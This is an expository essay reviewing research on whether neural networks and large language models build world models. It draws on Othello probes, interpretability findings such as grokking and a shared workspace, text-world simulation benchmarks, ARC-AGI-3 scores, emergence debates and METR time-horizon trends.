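A patchwork of enough heuristics could cover every case. For the taxi routes, it could be a table that gives the best next turn for each current corner and destination. With 4,580 corners, the table would have about 21 million entries, fewer than the smallest network has weights. It would still work after a detour, because it has an entry for every corner the taxi might reach. It would also give the same directions to any two taxis at the same corner with the same destination, however they got there. A network could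 therefore pass the detour test without having a map, although the test can still show that a network fails to keep track of the taxi's position.

Closing a street would distinguish the two, as it distinguished Alice's list of routes from Beth's map. Researchers could train a network a little further on a few hundred trips that avoid the closed street, then test it on trips between other places. If it avoided the street everywhere, its routes would have to depend on some shared record of that street. If it avoided the street only on trips like those in the examples, it would be behaving like the table.

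Such a test measures how far the effects of a small amount of new information spread, which can be a matter of degree. A heuristic may cover one square, a row or the whole board, and the more cases each heuristic covers, the fewer heuristics have to change. The taxi networks also varied widely in how well they handled detours, though all were transformers trained to predict the next turn. A compact model and a long list of special cases are clearly different mechanisms, but a network can fall anywhere between them.

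Reuse across tasks is another sign that a network has a world model. Brodjian and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chawla, Hall and Lovato, who trained one transformer on several versions of Othello and found that it used largely the same internal representation of the board for all of them. A network with a separate set of heuristics for each version could have played without a shared representation.

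The AI researcher Andrew Ng took the original Othello work as support for the view that language models build world models. But *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) warns that a system may reason well with a model it has acquired and still be unable to acquire another. Othello-GPT needed 20 million games to learn its board, and the edits and coherence tests give no evidence that it would learn another game's board any faster.

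## What large language models contain and how they behave

Researchers can check a network that plays Othello against the game's complete rules, but they have no complete set of rules against which to check a large language model. They can look for particular facts in the model's activations, alter those activations, and see whether its answers change. They can also test how well the model predicts the next state of an environment or learns to act in a new one.

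### Maps of places and dates

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported, in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, that Meta's Llama 2 language models held rough geographical and historical information in a simple form. They gave the models the names of places and trained linear probes to read each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. Plotted together, the predicted locations look like a blurred map of the world. Other probes read dates, such as the year in which a historical figure died. The probes also worked for names outside their training data.

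This was good evidence against the view that language models store only counts of which words follow which, but weaker evidence of a world model. Writers mention Lyon together with Marseille more often than with Osaka, so a network that records which names occur together has much of the information needed to locate them. The coordinates also never change, and they contain nothing about how to get from Lyon to Osaka or what happens to travellers when an airport closes, so they are not a transition model.

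As with Othello-GPT, a successful probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a stronger experiment on grammar. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is", a model must register that the subject is plural. When researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, the model became worse at choosing the correct verb form. Much of the later evidence comes from experiments like this.

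### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, sort the internal evidence into three tiers of understanding.

A model has *conceptual* understanding if a single internal feature responds to a thing in its many forms. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in the company's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge whether the input names it, describes it in another language or shows a picture of it. The feature also affects what the model writes. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

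*State-of-the-world* understanding connects such features into facts, for example that the bridge is in San Francisco. Training sets some of these connections permanently, while others change as the model processes its input, the way Othello-GPT's record of the board changes from move to move.

*Principled* understanding replaces a list of facts with a procedure that generates them. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a tiny network that learned to add numbers modulo 113, which means starting again from 0 after 112, much as a clock starts again after 12. For instance, 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13. The network first memorised its training examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to get nearly all the other sums right as well. Researchers who took it apart found that it turned the two numbers, a and b, into angles on a circle and added the angles. It then gave every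 possible answer c a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for five different values of k, and added up the scores. With k = 1, the correct answer scores 1, but its two neighbours score 0.998, so a small error could tip the choice. With k = 40, to take another value for illustration, the neighbours fall to −0.61, but an answer that is wrong by 17 scores 0.99. Only the correct answer scores 1 for every k, so it stands out in the total.

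This network reaches the top tier even though it can only add whole numbers below 113, so the tiers do not rank systems from narrow to general. Beckmann and Queloz apply them to the mechanisms that carry out a particular task. A large model may have mechanisms on all three tiers, along with many that involve no understanding at all.

### Several mechanisms for one answer

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers developed a way to diagram how a model's internal features influence one another and its answer to a single prompt. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, as revealed by this method. One mechanism estimates the sum at about 92, another computes its last digit, 5, and a third computes its last two digits, 95. The first two would have been enough, since 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

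The model recalls facts in a similar way. When it completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and makes sports in general more likely, including football. A separate pathway responds to the name, strengthening "basketball" and weakening the alternatives.

Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, and compare it to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. A worse mechanism can override a better one. For example, researchers have found a circuit that handles the logical form of a syllogism correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the content can outweigh it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument concluding that some apples are institutions than one concluding that all apples are fruits.

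Merullo and colleagues, whose 2025 work Beckmann and Queloz discuss, separated some of the mechanisms. They looked for weights that matter a lot for a few inputs but hardly affect the average error. Removing these weights suppressed word-for-word recitation and answers from memory, but largely preserved logical reasoning and the ability to answer questions about a supplied text.

A language model seems to be partly like Alice, the newcomer with memorised routes through the town, and partly like Beth, the newcomer with a map. It may have a compact procedure for one subject and a stock of special cases for another, which makes the proposed difference in kind hard to apply.

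### The shared workspace

Beckmann and Queloz thought that these mechanisms had little central coordination, but Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that many of them read from a common store. The idea comes from *global workspace theory* in neuroscience. In this theory, the brain's many specialised processes mostly run separately, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace that the other processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a part of the network that does the same job as this workspace, without taking a position on whether language models have experiences.

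At each layer, a language model adds information to a long list of numbers, h, for every word or piece of a word in the text. The list at the final layer determines the next word. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change to h at layer ℓ alters the final list, at the same position t and at every later position t′. They averaged the result over 1,000 samples of text:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

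The method is called the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, because such a table of rates of change is a Jacobian. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) and converting the result into words gives a ranked list of the words that the activation makes more likely, now or later. Averaging removes effects peculiar to one sentence, so the list reflects what the activation would generally lead the model to say if the occasion arose.

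In the study's main example, the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" at the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then measured how strongly the activation pointed in the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts, and changed nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 prompts that also required an unspoken intermediate step. The swap produced the answer matching the new concept in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

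The direction for "spider" might have contained a little of "8", in which case swapping the animals would have inserted the answer directly. To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network's layers than swapping the answers, so the model apparently identified the animal first and then computed the number of legs.

They also tested whether many different operations can use the same stored concept. The same exchange of France for China made the model give China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the method worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers. Numbers may not pass through the workspace, or the researchers may have applied the lens in the wrong place.

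Finally, they removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position over a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy fell almost to zero on the two-step questions but hardly changed on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Accuracy on school mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered at once, presumably because the written steps replaced those it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

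The researchers work for Anthropic and used its models, so outside checks are valuable. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but it falls far short of repeating the whole study.

### Whether the workspace is an integrated model

The France experiment is the best reason to think so. Replacing one country in the workspace changes the answers to several unrelated questions, just as all of Beth's routes changed when the council closed a street and she changed one entry on her map. A model that stored every question and answer separately would have no single place to make such a change.

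But the workspace does not contain the map. When "ant" replaces "spider", the workspace only passes the word "ant" to whatever mechanism elsewhere in the network supplies the fact that ants have six legs. The workspace is also small. At a typical position, about 25 lens directions are active, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

The lens also produces only a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues note that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how these belong together. Similarly, "dog", "man" and "bite" could describe a dog biting a man or a man biting a dog. They think it plausible that the model adds some structure that their method misses, but a world model needs to represent how things are related, and they have not yet found such relations.

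Another of their experiments counts more directly against a single integrated world model. They gave Claude a passage in Spanish and then, while it processed a question about the passage, replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. Claude then answered that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. If all four tasks had relied on one record of the language, all four answers should have changed. They had left the activations at the passage itself unchanged, so Claude could still draw on those, but different tasks evidently got the same information from different places.

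Language models show some signs of step-by-step prediction. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. In another test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet and had "fight" ready as the last word before it began the line. Replacing this with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme affected an earlier word. In both cases the model carried an intermediate result forward, which a rollout also requires. But the first test involved arithmetic and the second involved the model's own next words, so neither tested whether the model can predict how an environment will respond to an action.

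The workspace could still be the component that general systems have and narrow ones lack. To show this, researchers would have to find it in general systems but not in narrow ones. Gurnee and colleagues studied large commercial models almost exclusively. They do not know whether small models have a weaker workspace or none, or whether it appears gradually or suddenly during training.

### Illegal chess moves

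Gary Marcus argues from the behaviour of language models that they have no world models, and he thinks they perform much worse as a result. His *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025) defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some part of the world. Ordinary software commonly uses such models. A chess program, for example, keeps a record of the board and changes it after each move, and a word processor keeps a record of the document.

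Marcus's main example is chess, because its rules are fixed and must appear many times in the training data. Language models play the opening reasonably well, which he attributes to imitation. Only 20 positions are possible after White's first move, and many books give the usual replies. By the middle of the game there are billions of possible positions, few of which the model can have seen, and it starts to make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained to Marcus that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but it tried that move in a game that a reader sent him. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3 to make illegal moves after four and six moves. In one game, o3 tried to capture with a pawn that was shielding its own king from the black queen.

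These failures are good evidence that the models did not keep a reliable record of the board, because a program with a complete record of the position and the rules would never make such a move. They are weaker evidence that the models had no record at all, since one wrong square out of 64 can be enough to make a player overlook the threat to its king. Millière and Buckner draw on the distinction between *performance*, how well a system does on a test, and *competence*, the underlying ability. A system may fail a test for reasons other than a lack of competence, just as it may pass by using a shortcut.

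A motley mix of mechanisms could also explain why the queen jumped over the knight. One mechanism can produce a statement of the rule while another selects the move without applying it. Marcus is right that a system that states a rule and then breaks it is hard to trust, whichever explanation is correct.

He also defines a world model more strictly than prediction requires. He objects that nobody can point to where a language model stores all its information about a particular person, but a world model can be spread through a network. Persistence can also come from outside the network. A model that writes out the position after every move has a lasting record that it can consult and correct, and the workspace study suggests that written steps can substitute for internal ones.

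Marcus tested models from 2025 or earlier, which are no longer current. He also reports beating Grok 3 at tic-tac-toe in four moves after replacing X and O with other letters. Kolasani and colleagues' ranking of chess-playing language models is also from 2025, so it cannot show whether the models of late 2026 still make illegal moves. Marcus's broader claim is that language models never form proper models of anything and do everything by mimicry. This claim is easier to check against newer systems, because it implies that they should do badly in environments nobody has described to them.

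### Predicting what a text world will do next

A more direct test is to use a language model as the simulator. Researchers describe a situation in words and name an action, and the model has to describe what happens next. This tests for a transition model, but only of the environment described.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, did this with five text environments, which cover household tasks (ALFWorld), simple science experiments (SciWorld), adventure games (TextWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and calls to software tools (StableToolBench). They tested seven large models with instructions alone and then with three worked examples. They also further trained two small open models on records of an agent acting in these environments. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real outcome exactly.

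They then tested longer rollouts in the first four environments. An agent tried to complete a task in the simulator, and the researchers repeated its actions in the real environment. The last column of the table shows the success rate of the repeated actions divided by the agent's success rate when it worked directly in the real environment. For example, GPT-4o completed 57.4% of the ALFWorld tasks with actions repeated from the simulator and 58.0% when it worked directly, a ratio of 0.99. The figures in the column are averages over seven agents.

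| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after further training | Success ratio with the trained Qwen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 65% | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 57% | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 18% | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 59% | 57% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 48.9% | – |

With a few examples, a general model can predict much of what happens in a household or a laboratory, so it contains something that works as a transition model. But Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model with seven billion weights, was far more accurate after suitable training, even though it is much less capable overall than Claude Sonnet 4.5. As with AlphaZero and Gato, the most accurate simulator was not the most general system.

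The scores without examples probably understate what the large models could do. GPT-5 scored 13% in SciWorld without examples, the lowest of the seven, but 49% with three examples. Three examples cannot teach a model much science, so they must have helped mainly by showing it which details to include and how to phrase them.

Exact matching is also a strict standard. At 70.6% accuracy per step, the trained model would describe ten consecutive steps of TextWorld correctly only 3% of the time if its errors were independent. Yet plans made inside it worked about 92% as often as plans made in the real game, so many of its errors must have been harmless, such as describing the same room in other words. Conversely, *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) warns that a close match in wording does not guarantee that an agent would make the same decision. For example, a predicted shopping page might get only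 one digit of the price wrong, but that error could change whether the agent buys.

The results also depend on what causes a change. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that on ByteSized32, a 2024 test that used many transitions from text games, models had particular trouble with changes that the environment produces by itself and with those that require arithmetic. The result of opening a drawer is easier to predict because the command nearly describes it. It is harder to predict that water on a stove will keep heating while the player is busy elsewhere, because the latest command doesn't mention the water.

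Predicting what other people will do is harder still. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested language models on records of Diplomacy, a board game in which several players give orders to their armies and fleets at the same time. After a rollout of five steps, most models almost never predicted the whole board correctly. This doesn't necessarily mean they were bad at predicting each step, since a model that got each new board right half the time would get five in a row right only 3% of the time. Models trained further on the game lost much less accuracy during a rollout than models given only instructions.

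The same study tested prediction under intervention by changing a player's orders and asking the models for the new board. When the change made no difference to the real board, even the models with further training predicted a difference more than half the time. They did far better when they were also given the other players' orders, so much of the error came from not knowing what the others would do. A human player would have the same difficulty.

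Models show the same weakness on long computer procedures. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes experiments by Mei and colleagues in which models identified the next state after a single step fairly reliably but were much worse at planning a whole procedure. A language model can thus simulate one environment well and another poorly, and can be accurate over one step but not over many. These differences in coverage and horizon do not suggest that the models fall into two groups.

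### Learning an unfamiliar environment

All these environments resemble things that people have written about at length. A system that copes only with familiar environments might have a great many world models but be unable to make new ones. Some benchmarks therefore put systems in unfamiliar environments and let them find out the rules by acting.

In 2025 Warrier and colleagues proposed a method called WorldTest in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning*. An agent first explores an environment without any goal or reward, then receives a task in a related but altered environment. While exploring, the agent, like Wentworth's regulator, doesn't know what task it will face, so it cannot simply look for actions that score well.

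Warrier and colleagues applied the method to 43 small grid worlds, with three kinds of task: filling in missing parts of a recording of the world, planning how to reach a goal, and detecting that one of the world's rules has changed. The 517 people tested did better than three leading AI models. Giving the models more computing time helped in some worlds but not in others. By late 2026 the ranking may well be out of date, but the design still has a clear advantage, because a good model of the world would help with all three tasks, while a memorised routine might help with only one.

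ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's puzzles, is a set of interactive games that come without instructions. The player has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score by an AI system was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

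On the same day, the foundation also published a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The two scores differ because they came from different harnesses. *Agentic Large Language Models* defines a *harness* as the code around a model that builds its prompts, calls tools and manages the state of a task. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, which does not depend on any one company's features. The 99.9% comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, which is the text available to the model at any moment.

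Good context management could help a great deal in a long game. A model might discover on its tenth move that blue tiles open doors. By its three-hundredth move, the record of the game may be too long to keep in full. If the shortened version leaves out this rule, the model has to discover it again. A harness that preserves such discoveries would raise the score without any change to the network.

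The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, so it is the one to compare with the earlier 0.50% and 30.16%. The 99.9% figure is for GPT-6 Astra with memory aids from its developer. It may be more useful to a customer who will have the same aids, but it isn't evidence of a further rise from 62.7%. The aids also complicate the question of where a world model is. If the harness keeps a written record of the rules the model has worked out, then part of the world model is outside the network but still inside the system.

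Either score is hard to reconcile with Marcus's claim that language models only mimic. Either also makes a 2025 observation by Beckmann and Queloz out of date. They distinguished *crystallised* understanding, which is fixed during training, from *fluid* understanding, which involves discovering a new principle on the spot. They noted that language models usually had difficulty with the fluid kind, and cited the earlier ARC puzzles as the main test of it. GPT-6 Astra's results are strong evidence that a language model can now work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, at least on a small grid.

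The scores do not show how the model does this, because three methods could produce the same moves. The model might build a compact set of rules and plan with them, as Beth would with a new map. It might recognise each game as a blend of types it saw in training and adjust a familiar strategy, the possibility that made Ruthenis doubt board games as a test. Or it might write a program that simulates the game and use it to search for a solution, in which case the simulator would be as explicit as Deep Blue's.

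Changing one rule of a game that a system has already solved would help distinguish between these possibilities, just as closing a street distinguishes Alice from Beth. If blue tiles began to close doors instead of opening them, a system that plans from a set of rules should soon change its plan, even for rooms it has not entered.

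## Whether capability jumps as systems grow

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months. AI systems may have crossed a threshold, but a score can also jump while the underlying ability improves steadily. A network can also change suddenly inside without a jump in its score. Researchers try to distinguish these cases by comparing models of different sizes and examining single networks at many points in their training.

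### One task scored two ways

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper plotted accuracy against scale. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) recounts that on some benchmarks, accuracy stayed at or near zero over several scales before it rose far above chance. Multi-step reasoning was one of the abilities that seemed to appear this way.

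In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attributed many jumps in capability to how the models were scored. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they replotted results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth improvement, though they accepted that some real jumps might exist.

Take a test in which models add numbers whose sum has ten digits. If a model gets each digit right with probability q, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole sum right with probability q^10. Six models, each larger than the last, might score as follows:

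| Model | Digits right | Whole sums right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 11% |
| 5 | 90% | 35% |
| 6 | 99% | 90% |

The share of correct digits rises by about ten points from each model to the next. The first three models almost never get a whole sum right, while the sixth nearly always does, so someone who saw only the whole-sum column might think the sixth model had acquired a new ability.

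A pass mark has the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden score that rises in proportion to the logarithm of a model's size, while the benchmark records only whether the score exceeds a fixed value. If the pass mark is 65 and three models score 50, 60 and 70, the benchmark shows two failures and a success.

All-or-nothing scoring is reasonable, since an accountant can't use a total with only nine of its ten digits correct. The jump in usefulness is real, as in Yudkowsky's example of a self-reproducing organism that is 95% finished and so can't reproduce. But that jump isn't evidence that the largest model contains something the smaller ones lack.

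The objection does not explain away every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) used two multiple-choice exams to test models at intermediate points in training. Besides accuracy, it measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer and the Brier score, both of which are continuous. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. A model that divides its probability equally among four answers scores 0.75. If it raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.3 and lowers the others equally, its score improves to 0.65, so even slight progress is visible.

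On all three measures, performance started to climb only after the *pre-training loss*, the model's average error in predicting text, had fallen below a certain value. Du and colleagues therefore define an emergent ability by loss instead of model size. This is good evidence that scoring does not explain everything. But the curve bends upward at that value instead of jumping, and models just past the bend are only slightly better than models just before it. The bend also doesn't show what changed inside the models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Lu and colleagues that attributes supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and the use of examples in the prompt. On that account, the models combine abilities they already had instead of gaining a new one.

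The dispute was still open in 2025 and 2026, but its focus had moved from graphs of accuracy to what happens inside networks and during their training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time in small transformers, and takes this as a sign of real reorganisation. The agreement would be more convincing if the measures were clearly independent, since a change in vocabulary can easily change average word length.

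Even a real jump in one ability need not make a system much more general. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence. *Emergence* (2025) quotes them as saying that emergent intelligence involves "increasingly efficient" use of capabilities to solve problems. A model that suddenly learned to add would gain a capability, but it would count as more intelligent in their sense only if it also used its existing capabilities more efficiently.

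### How small errors limit long simulations

The arithmetic of the ten-digit sum also applies to rollouts. If each step is right with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, the chance that L steps are all right is p^L. Setting this equal to one half gives the length that the system reaches half the time:

L = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Length reached half the time | Chance of 100 correct steps |
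|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 37% |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 90% |

For accuracies close to 1, L is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Raising accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point but makes the usable simulation ten times as long. The system needs only a more accurate version of the component it already has, not a new one.

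*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that short tests understate progress. Suppose successive models have error rates of 8%, 4%, 2% and 1% per step. On a test of single steps, the gains shrink from four percentage points to two and then to one, so progress seems to be slowing, but the length of task the models can complete doubles each time.

The formula depends heavily on errors being independent. Suppose a system makes no errors in nine rollouts out of ten, because it has modelled the situation correctly, but gets a tenth of the steps wrong in the tenth rollout. Its average accuracy per step is still 0.99, yet 90% of its rollouts are correct for a hundred steps, compared with 37% if the errors were independent. The formula also assumes constant accuracy per step, but *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that language models do not maintain this on long tasks. If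 accuracy falls as a task goes on, the usable length is shorter than a test of the first few steps would suggest.

Correcting errors can help as much as avoiding them. A system that is right 99% of the time and repairs nine in ten of its errors before they do any damage will last as long as one that is right 99.9% of the time. Repair requires something to check against. A robot can check where its arm ended up, while a system simulating next year can only compare its predictions with one another or with rules it already has. Some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, also cannot be undone. Error correction is a matter of degree, although a defender of a difference in kind could call it a new component. A system can catch a tenth of its errors or nine tenths, and the usable length grows with the share it catches.

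The formula underestimates success when errors are harmless. For example, the trained Qwen model's plans for TextWorld worked nearly as often as plans made in the real game.

### Grokking

Compounding error can make results jump without a change of mechanism, but in *grokking* the mechanism itself changes. Beckmann and Queloz describe a small network that adds modulo 113. It went from memorising sums to computing them, and its accuracy on new sums rose steeply.

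To find out when this change took place, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2023) started with the finished network's algorithm. That algorithm uses only a few key frequencies, the values of k in the formula for scoring each answer. Nanda and colleagues went back to earlier stages of training, removed every other frequency and measured the network's error, which they call the *restricted loss*. It shows how well the unfinished algorithm would do if nothing interfered with it. They also measured the *excluded loss*, which is the error after removing only the key frequencies. Removing them would barely affect a network that relied only on memorised answers, but one that relied on the algorithm would do badly.

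Both measures changed continuously before test accuracy suddenly rose. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases: memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. A *circuit* is a group of connected parts of a network that carries out one job. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports that accuracy rises during cleanup, when the general algorithm already exists but noise from the memorised answers obscures it.

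Gradual changes can then have a sudden effect. Suppose that, on a new sum, the algorithm adds 2 points to the correct answer and noise adds 3 to a wrong one, so the network gets the sum wrong. If the algorithm's contribution grows to 2.5 and the noise falls to 2.4, the network gets it right. When this happens on thousands of sums at about the same time, accuracy on the whole test rises sharply.

Training removes the memorised answers because of *weight decay*, which steadily pushes the network to keep its weights small. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) summarises an explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a general one. The memorising circuit needs larger weights for each sum it stores, while the general circuit needs the same weights however many of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113 it covers. Varma and colleagues predicted from this that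 networks could also go back from the general algorithm to memorising, which they called *ungrokking*, and confirmed it by experiment.

Grokking partly fits Ruthenis's prediction that a new mechanism will appear inside a system before its effects do. But he expected the mechanism to appear at a definite moment, whereas in grokking it forms gradually alongside the old one. Recalling a sum and computing it are different in kind, but the network does some of both for much of its training.

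Researchers could define the progress measures only after reverse-engineering the trained network, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, so the measures can't help them watch for a mechanism that nobody has seen yet. The network was also as narrow after grokking as before.

### Sudden changes in language models

Chance plays a large part in whether a network finds a general solution. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared networks that differed only in their *random seed*, a number that determines their starting weights, among other things. On addition problems of unfamiliar length, the networks fell into two clusters, those that had learned to generalise and those that had not. The two clusters remained when the researchers checked whether strict scoring was responsible by replacing it with a continuous measure, the network's error on the worst-predicted token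 of each answer.

Here a smooth average hides a jump, which is the reverse of the lesson from the scoring dispute. Suppose each network either can do a task or fails it completely, and that one network in ten succeeds at a small size, five in ten at a medium size and nine in ten at a large one. Average accuracy then climbs steadily from 10% to 90%.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) looked for the same effect in five sizes of Pythia language models, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds for each size. Abilities appeared suddenly and at unpredictable points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns that the task required. *Attention* is how a transformer selects which earlier words to use when processing the current one. For example, to continue "The keys to the cabinet", a model has to look back past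 "cabinet" to "keys".

This is the best evidence here for jumps that come from a change of mechanism in language models, since it links the improvement to something identifiable inside them. But the models are tiny by current standards, and each pattern serves particular tasks. A model that acquires hundreds of such patterns at different times will have hundreds of small jumps, and it need not have become general at any one of them.

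### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress using the time that tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task, timed by human experts, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. A model with a two-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes an expert two hours.

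*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that AI agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than doing any single step. Compounding errors would produce this pattern. If errors were independent, models would only need to halve their errors per minute of human work to double their horizon.

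Progress then sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, though in March METR corrected recent models' horizons down by up to a fifth. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. In January she had expected the best horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March this already seemed much too conservative to her.

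The rise from five hours to twelve is weak evidence of a jump. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and the model could do most of the tasks available. In May METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. These tests could easily have missed a sudden leap in ability that spring.

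METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker where success depends on judgment. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can most easily train models by trial and error on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. How quickly models improve at a task therefore depends partly on whether developers can check the results.

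Time horizons also have a scoring problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A slight improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but a further tenfold increase, to five hours, takes a much larger improvement. This may explain some of the rapid growth in short horizons, but it cannot explain the growth from one hour to twelve.

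### An index of many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines each model's scores on at least four benchmarks, from a pool of more than three dozen, into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points on this scale and GPT-5 has 150.

Epoch AI found in one analysis that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. In a later analysis, with data up to September 2026, it separated *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, from other models. It found that the best score rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024, and by 6 for non-reasoning models.

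The arrival of reasoning models is the nearest thing to a jump in these data. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first of them, Epoch's trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and its line for other models was at about 132.6. The 4.7-point gap equals roughly nine months of progress at the older rate. The uncertainty is considerable, since the 90% interval for o1-mini, the better of the two models released that day, runs from 133 to 138. If the gap is real, it came with a new way of training and using language models that did not involve adding a separate world model.

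The models also don't fall into two groups. Among models scoring above 100 in Epoch's table, the largest gap between neighbouring scores is 2.2 points, which is smaller than the uncertainty in most individual scores. This is fair evidence against a large gap in overall performance, though an index that combines many tests tends to hide gaps that exist on any one of them.

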